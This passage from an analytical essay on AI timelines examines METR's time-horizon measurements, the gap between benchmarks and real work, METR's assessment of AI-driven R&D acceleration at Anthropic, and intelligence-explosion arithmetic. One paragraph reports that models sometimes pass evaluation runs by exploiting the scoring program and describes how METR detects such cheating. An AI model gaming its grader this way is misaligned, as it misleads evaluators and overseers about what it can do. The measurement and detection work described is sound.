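The evidence is thinnest for the long tasks that the extrapolation depends on. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The longest task takes about 30 hours, so a working month is more than five times as long as anything in the set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all the tasks in it.

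Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours or rises steeply. If it levels off, models would manage month-long tasks sooner than the table suggests, and if it rises steeply, they would take longer to get there.

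Their reanalysis doesn't undermine the overall trend. They also scored each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and the rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's chart. METR seems to be measuring something real, even if hours are an imperfect unit for it.

Cheating makes the measurement harder still. A model sometimes passes a run by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before anyone changes a score. Suppose a model passes 60% of its runs on 16-hour tasks but cheated in a third of those passes, and that its odds of passing halve each time task length doubles. If METR accepted every pass, the odds would be 3 to 2 and the model's horizon would be 24 hours. If METR discarded the cheating runs, the model would have passed half of the remainder,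 for a horizon of 16 hours. If METR counted them as failures, the success rate would be 40% and the horizon just under 11 hours. The highest figure is more than double the lowest, a difference equivalent to at least three months of progress, even though the model is the same.

### Is half the time good enough?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, thinks METR's headline number has little to do with dependable work. He points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that even if Mythos Preview had exhausted METR's tasks at 50% success, many remained difficult at 80% and more at 95%. GPT-5's time horizon on the older task set was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

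Requiring 80% success, though, delays a horizon of one working month by only six to 13 months, depending on the doubling time. The 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% one, so a model whose 80% horizon is a quarter as long is two doublings behind.

If odds halve with each doubling of length, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success reaches 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different pattern, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, which would give about 14 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability, but that is a guess. How much the gap between 50% and 99% matters depends on how hard the work is to check.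 A programmer can run tests on an AI's code and throw away the failures, so a 50% success rate may save her a lot of time. It would be useless to someone who had to repeat a month's work to find out whether the AI had done it properly.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, and models do worse without them. METR rated most of the tasks in its original study for messiness on a scale of 0 to 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. None of the tasks requires working with other people. METR also found that models did substantially worse when it judged the overall quality of their work than when a program scored it.

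The human times also favor AI, because METR bases them on how long a task would take a new employee or freelancer. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. At that speed, a 167-hour task might take a company's own engineer about 17 hours, so AI would save the company two days of work rather than a month.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeeded alone on real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

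OpenAI and Naam draw very different lessons from figures like these, and a rough calculation shows why. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. These estimates are tentative because they rely on only two groups of tasks, and staff may have changed what they delegate. Naam focuses on 80% success. He puts OpenAI's horizon at 16 minutes after adjusting for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and Google's at nine minutes. He calculates that projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times too high, respectively.

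A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stays constant, real work is only 20 months behind METR's tasks at one doubling every four months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case adding a fixed delay to a benchmark date won't give the date for real work. Seven months of data from one company isn't enough to show whether the gap is growing, but that question matters more for AGI timelines than whether METR's doubling time is 89 days or four months.

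Models also do worse on other tests of real work than the main chart suggests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results clearly useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

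### Evidence from other tests

Other measures also show capabilities rising, which suggests that METR's result isn't simply due to an unusual choice of tasks. The best score on Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

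An ECI point has no meaning outside the index, but Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, fourteen points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, and OpenAI's figure gives one every 3.7 months. This is good evidence for a doubling time of about four months, but it isn't fully independent because the rule comes from models that METR tested.

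Scores on individual benchmarks such as FrontierMath have risen even faster. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that people can solve without special knowledge. Second Thoughts observed in 2025 that AI failed almost completely on the second version. The ARC Prize Foundation released a third version in March 2026, when the best model scored about 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. A large part of a score can therefore come from the software around a model.

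These tests use different tasks from METR's, but they share the weakness that a computer can check the answers, which lets companies train models by trial and error on similar problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Rising scores on several benchmarks at once are strong evidence of progress on checkable problems, but much weaker evidence of progress in management, teaching or choosing what to research.

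### What a date for AGI would require

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons in other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, also grew exponentially from very different levels, although the data were less robust. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

Suppose that in March 2026, when AI had a 16-hour horizon on software, its horizon in some other occupation was only ten minutes. It would need ten doublings to reach a working month there. If each doubling takes four months, it would get there in the middle of 2029. At a year each, it would get there in 2036. All of METR's software measurements are consistent with both dates. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, AGI would not arrive until the later date.

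Even the idea of a horizon may not apply outside software. METR found that the time humans need for video-understanding tasks predicted AI success poorly, and Nguyen and Fithian note that Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of ordinary work. If longer tasks in an occupation aren't reliably harder for AI, a longer horizon is little evidence of how much of the job AI can do. Some jobs also consist of knowing a client for years or persuading colleagues, which no set of separate tasks captures.

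Measured capabilities make AGI by 2030 plausible, but only if progress carries over to work that is hard to check, the gap between benchmarks and real work stops growing, and companies can keep up the current pace. If all three conditions hold, there is good reason to expect AGI within a few years. A reader who doubts the first could still accept every number METR has published and expect AGI in the 2040s. The case for automated coding is much stronger because it requires far less generalisation from METR's tasks. Automated coding may also bring AGI sooner, since AI research involves a great deal of coding. If AI speeds up that research, the doubling time will shrink and even the earliest dates in the table could be too late.

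## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development at Anthropic. METR studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks and reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI had helped to double the pace of progress there. If METR is right, forecasts that assume a constant doubling time put AGI too late. But outsiders will struggle to check this finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

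### What METR did

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers tried to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change came from AI, and whether anything would prevent further acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists what they had to work with:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
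- records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become, and how much computing power it used
- staff numbers, and internal attempts to credit progress to particular people
- the amount of code written and the amount spent on running AI agents
- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them
- about 15 interviews with key staff

Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

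Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

METR's staff thought beforehand that a marked acceleration would be surprising, according to the German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Good ideas get harder to find, and progress had relied heavily on growth in computing power, so an acceleration would have required some other input to grow remarkably fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected an acceleration factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi.

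METR gave Anthropic a roughly 100-page report, and Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and point out where a redaction mattered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

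According to thezvi, METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers have to trust METR's judgment in interpreting the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it.

### Has progress really doubled?

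Most of the public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, it has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's models gained about as much in that year as in the previous two.

METR could detect this partly because it had scores for unreleased models. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. The Indian Express lists three of the unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. They finished training between July and October 2026. Without the unreleased models, the data could show a single jump in early 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, and no lasting change of pace.

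Suppose the index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds nine more before progress returns to normal. The index gains 19 points in the first year, which looks like an acceleration factor of 1.9, but only 10 in the second. Researchers need to see later models to tell a jump from a lasting acceleration. Infobae reports that Anthropic had estimated a factor of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The higher figure makes a lasting acceleration more likely, although a few months of data can't rule out a second jump.

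The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. It covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models belong in the calculation, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It also leaves out uncertainty about how to put scores from different benchmarks on one scale, which requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. For example, a rise from 80% to 90% is a small improvement if the remaining tasks are slightly harder than the rest, but a large one if they are much harder. When METR varied that assumption, the acceleration factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

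The factor also falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). One possible reason is that Anthropic had been improving more slowly than its rivals. Suppose Anthropic gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 afterwards, while its rivals gained 14 throughout. Anthropic's pace would have risen by a factor of 1.9, but it would be only 1.36 times its rivals' pace. Some of the apparent acceleration would then be Anthropic catching up. METR lists an unusually slow period between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

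The estimate may also be too high because the AECI, like METR's time horizons, mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. But it could be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world.

Like the AECI, Anthropic's confidential August figures suggest that AI development is speeding up. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from them that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public report that month put the factor below 2, which METR thinks "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

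Based on the public evidence alone, AI is probably speeding up development at Anthropic, but the speedup could be anywhere from slight to nearly threefold. The case for a speedup close to twofold depends on METR having correctly interpreted evidence that isn't public.

### How much of it comes from AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, was not the cause. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

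Progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Human researchers developed the reasoning models that drove the acceleration Epoch AI found in April 2026. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are among the redacted parts, so the 80% is harder for outsiders to assess than the doubling.

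METR's interviews suggest that AI might be helping by making more experiments worth trying. One researcher told METR that some experiments used to not be worth the day or two of coding they needed. Now that AI writes the code, staff try far more ideas. For now, AI mostly assists people rather than doing research alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own productivity. In Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had given half that figure for Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people put little effort into their answers and a faster researcher may still wait days for a training run.

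Critics had already faulted earlier surveys of this kind. When Anthropic reported that Mythos made staff four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) criticized another Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and added that people are poorly calibrated when answering such questions.

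Experiments would be better evidence than polls, but they have become hard to run. METR used to measure how much AI sped up software developers by having them do some tasks with AI and some without. In February, METR (2026) judged its latest trial unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably record how long each task took when developers ran several agents at once.

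Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI carries out, using an R&D Automation Index that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. Claude reached AL4 on 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It had not reached AL5 in any area. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, and about 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

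The share of work Claude does is different from how much it speeds up a researcher. If Claude did 26% of her work instantly and the rest took as long as before, she would finish in 74% of the time, making her only 1.35 times as fast. To become ten times as fast, she would also have to do the remaining work more than seven times as fast. If the tenfold figures are anywhere near right, most of the gain must come from tasks that people still lead, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

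### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the work of individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report.

Capability depends on how much computing power a company uses for training and on how efficiently its software uses that power. Multiplying the two gives what researchers call effective compute. Suppose software supplies a share *s* of normal progress and growth in computing power supplies the rest. If the normal rate is 1, software contributes *s* and computing power 1 − *s*. To reach a rate of 2 while computing power grows as before, software has to contribute 2 − (1 − *s*), or 1 + *s*. Compared with its old contribution,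 that is an increase by a factor of

(1 + *s*) / *s* = 1 + 1/*s*

The factor is 3 if half of normal progress comes from software, and 2.5 if two-thirds does. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Better software in turn requires both researchers and computing power for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model (called Cobb-Douglas) in which both matter equally:

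research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the desired increase in output. Doing research two to three times as fast therefore requires four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more help from AI each month to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months of faster progress, AI now provides a labour uplift of about 10. This means that without AI, Anthropic's researchers would have to think, read, type and do everything else about ten times as fast to get the same result. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and some of their work would overlap.

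The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies the first two steps to different values of *A*, the acceleration factor due to AI, and leaves out the allowance for harder ideas. For each value, software progress has to rise by a factor of 1 + (*A* − 1)/*s*.

| Acceleration due to AI | Required increase in software progress | Required labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
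| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

The uplift needed to double overall progress also depends on weighting labour and experiments equally. If labour counted for two-thirds of research and experiments for one-third, an uplift of only about 4 to 5 would be enough.

Cotra points out that her figure of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is weak support, because METR's own range of acceleration factors allows an uplift from 2 to 25, and almost any poll result in that range would have seemed to agree. In an earlier note, METR researchers used the growth in how much code Anthropic's staff produce to estimate that the uplift was plausibly more than 2, but that estimate holds only if the new code is as useful as the old.

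Her basic point still holds despite these doubts. A given acceleration factor is a much bigger effect than an increase in a researcher's productivity by the same factor, so a company that reports "less than 2" may already have researchers who work several times as fast as they used to.

### When the speed-up compounds

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Better software makes AI better at research, but each improvement also leaves fewer easy ideas to find. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on which effect is stronger.

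Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before, but the better AI doubles the effort available each time. Each doubling then takes three-quarters (1.5/2) as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take nine, just under seven and about five. Even an endless series of such doublings would take no more than 48 months in total.

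With the numbers swapped, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last, but the better AI provides only 1.5 times as much. The intervals between doublings grow from 12 months to 16 and then to 21, and the boost fades. The loop compounds when each doubling multiplies the available research effort by more than it multiplies the effort needed for the next one.

As in Cotra's calculation, if labour and experiment compute matter equally and experiment compute stays fixed, labour must grow by the square of the increase in research effort, so 1.5 times the effort takes 2.25 times the labour. For the loop to compound, AI would have to increase the labour uplift by a factor of more than 2.25 with every doubling of efficiency. More chips and staff would lower that requirement.

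This also means a large uplift is not enough for an intelligence explosion if it stops growing. Suppose AI made Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast and then never improved at research again. Research effort would rise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. But if each doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last, three extra doublings make further progress about 3.4 times as hard, enough to cancel the gain. Progress would drift back to its old rate, leaving the company almost three doublings ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A single measurement of the acceleration factor therefore can't show whether an intelligence explosion has begun. The growth of the uplift matters more, which is why the rise from 6 to 12 in Anthropic's polls would be important if the polls were reliable.

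How long each cycle takes also matters. In the 48-month example, the doublings eventually take weeks, then hours, then seconds, but nobody can train and test a new model in seconds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite at a fixed date unless the cycle time rapidly approaches zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. If each cycle took at least three months, the doublings in the example would get quicker for about three years and then continue at one every three months, which is still extraordinarily fast.

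METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data or computing power. It has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's estimates to mean that AI itself has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. (Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives 1.7 if the causes multiply and 1.8 if they add.) That puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the group's AI 2027 scenario.

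They estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human researchers in the field obsolete, would arrive.

| Method | Main assumption | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | The recent pace continues but does not increase | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
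| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | AI keeps taking over work as it has so far | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per index point | Each point adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software can improve explosively without more chips | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only simulations with a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 | The group's full model is otherwise sound | February 2027 |

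Most of these methods don't assume that progress will speed up further. The straight-line method gives 2027 because the recent pace is faster than the old one. Even a one-time doubling of the pace would therefore make the group's dates much earlier.

All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would satisfy most definitions of AGI.

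The similar dates are weaker evidence than they appear, because the methods draw on much of the same information from Anthropic. Some of the methods also depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through just the February and August figures for the automation index, 1% and 26%, reaches 90% around December 2027, but an S-shaped curve through the same points gets there early in 2027. Even with 90% of work at AL4, people would still oversee almost all of it. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which thezvi quotes, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

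The February 2027 date is the weakest. The AI Futures Project had updated its forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be sped up by at least 1.7 times in November. To get the new date, the project kept only the few simulations that matched METR's estimate.

Someone who trusts the simulations should respond to such a surprise by suspecting that METR's figure is too high. Suppose the true AI-driven factor is either 1.2 or 1.7, and the simulations give 1.7 a 4% chance. Suppose also that METR would publish an estimate like its actual one 80% of the time if the truth were 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were 1.2. METR's report would then raise the chance of 1.7 from 4% to only 25%. Someone who thinks the simulations were badly wrong has little reason to trust a date that comes from the few that were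 kept. Lifland and colleagues call their attempt to explain the error highly preliminary. They also found that the date moves later when they keep only simulations that also had a factor of 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those.

Mid-2027 to mid-2028 is a fairer summary of their evidence than February. It also assumes that gains on benchmarks carry over to research taste.

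### Does the speed-up reach real research?

Ramez Naam doubts this because AI performance on real research tasks at OpenAI has lagged far behind performance on benchmarks. He also complains that many forecasts share the same METR data. METR's new assessment partly addresses that complaint, since the AECI combines many benchmarks and METR also looked at training records and interviewed staff. The assessment also partly addresses another common doubt, that released models show a single jump and no lasting acceleration. But it doesn't remove Naam's main objection, because the estimate of 2 applies only to well-specified tasks.

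Naam's findings and METR's could both be correct. An AI that fails at most day-long tasks on its own may still save a researcher a day of coding if she divides up the work and checks each piece. Anthropic could then double its pace while its AI remained a poor independent researcher. The findings conflict instead with the forecasts for 2027, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to choose directions and interpret results without a person dividing up and checking its work.

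In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. These counts don't depend on benchmarks, and they measure finished results, which is closer to what Naam asks for. But AI companies keep many of their best algorithms secret, so an acceleration inside Anthropic might not appear in the public record for years.

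Revenue is easier to observe but can mislead. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate would have risen as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company's growth had sped up.

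METR examined only Anthropic. The figure is 1.4 when other developers' models are included, which may mean that Anthropic's rivals have sped up less. If Anthropic really is moving at twice the old pace and a rival is still moving at the old pace, Anthropic's lead grows each year by what used to be a full year of progress.

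## What could make AGI arrive later?

The earliest forecasts, in which AI replaces human AI researchers in 2027, depend on the speed-up at Anthropic continuing. It might not continue if chips or money ran short, if AI turned out to be bad at the parts of research that matter most, or if governments deliberately slowed the work. Some of these obstacles would delay AGI by months and others by decades.

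### Experiments need chips as well as researchers

An AI company can run thousands of copies of a model that does research, but the copies have to share the company's chips. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it. If that takes a week, a researcher who thinks ten times as fast still waits a week for the result.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. A better researcher might learn from one well-designed experiment what a worse one would learn from five. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research with a standard formula. If K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on computing power, then

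research effort = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, but if σ is below 1, more labour eventually adds almost nothing unless chips increase too. The formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas model that Cotra used when σ = 1, and the harmonic mean, 2 / (1/K + 1/L), when σ = ½ and the weights are equal. With the harmonic mean, if K and L both start at 1, ten times the labour gives 2 / (1 + 0.1), or about 1.8 times the research effort, and even unlimited labour would only double it.

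| Labour | Harmonic mean, equal weights | Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | Cobb-Douglas, labour weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Ten times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No limit | No limit |

The weight of 0.7 comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which bases it on labour's share of research spending in general. AI companies probably spend a larger share on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. With a labour weight of one-third, ten times the labour would give only 2.2 times the research effort.

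Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the balance between staff and chips at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. That gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean labour and chips replace each other easily. But the best models also grew, and a realistic experiment on a bigger model needs more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra labour useless without extra experiments.

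Both estimates rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assume that the ratio of research compute to training compute never changed, and a shift in that ratio could badly distort the second estimate. The data are too weak to tell whether chips hardly limit AI researchers or limit them almost completely.

METR's findings at Anthropic are more informative. If AI has sped up the company's overall progress by a factor of 1.7, as the AI Futures Project infers, then by Cotra's arithmetic software progress must be at least 2.1 times as fast. The harmonic mean with equal weights has a ceiling of 2, so if 1.7 is right, either the limit is looser than in this example or Anthropic also expanded its experiments unusually fast. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall factor of 1.3, which requires software progress only 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. Three to four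 times the labour would achieve that even under the harmonic mean, and Anthropic would already have used up at least half of the possible gain.

Smaller tests could ease a shortage of experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale reliably predicts the full-scale result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests, and AI may get better at designing these small tests. Companies can also run more experiments as they buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If labour could never replace experiments, software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion, but research effort could still grow at roughly that rate and ordinary progress would continue.

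Cunningham and colleagues also test the feedback loop without choosing a value for σ. They estimate that gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index through software alone requires about a 15% increase in software efficiency. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so that increase takes about 15% more research effort. Progress can therefore keep accelerating without more staff or chips only if the AI improvement from each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

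Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported becoming about four times as productive over roughly the same period. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, is about a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think 9% is probably too high, because staff overestimate their gains, but they also think the figure has been rising. By the same method, the doubling in staff's reported productivity by October would put the figure above the 15% threshold if Anthropic's models gained fewer than about five points over the same months. But polls of staff are weak evidence, so the loop could be on either side of the threshold.

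### Chips, power and money

METR found no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months, but many forecasts depend on growth lasting much longer. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company that spends $50 billion a year on computing and triples that every year would be spending about $4 trillion after four years, more than an eighth of the American economy. Better chips would postpone the necessary slowdown in spending, but only a much larger economy could prevent it.

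*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's time-horizon trend. It assumes that better software also comes from investment in computing, so the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of computing power. If growth in computing power fell from fourfold a year to twofold, which is half the exponential rate, a four-month doubling time would become eight months. Six doublings would then take four years instead of two. The model assumes there is no software-only explosion, in which AI researchers improve software quickly on a fixed stock of chips. If such an explosion is possible, slower growth in computing power would matter less.

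Local opposition could slow construction before money runs out. At least 20 American data centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate the value of cancellations over three years at $85 billion. Money may last longer because, as Todd points out, higher revenue pays for more computing. But investors still supply most of the money that AI companies spend, so budgets could shrink if investors lost confidence, even while sales were growing.

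Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how much the cost of running models will limit progress. Ord worries that recent gains have relied on letting models use more and more computing power on each task, which can't continue for long if every further gain multiplies the cost. Epoch AI emphasises how quickly the price of any given level of performance has fallen. Both can be right, because the newest abilities can become more expensive while older ones get cheaper.

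Suppose AI can do a month-long project for $60,000 that a person would do for $15,000. AI would match the person's cost in two years if its price halves every year, or in about seven months if it falls tenfold a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a person, so by that definition the price would cause no delay. High running costs are a serious obstacle only if prices stop falling or if each new ability costs many times more than the last.

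Companies could also run short of data. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) cited a median estimate that high-quality public training data would run out by 2028. Companies now also train models on purpose-built tasks, and AI can help build more of them. Such training works best where a program can check the answer, so a data shortage would probably slow progress most on work that is hard to score.

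### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model is receiving data unlike its training data. The agent was given the questions but not the papers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented chips for experiments and full access to the web. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's work as a conference submission.

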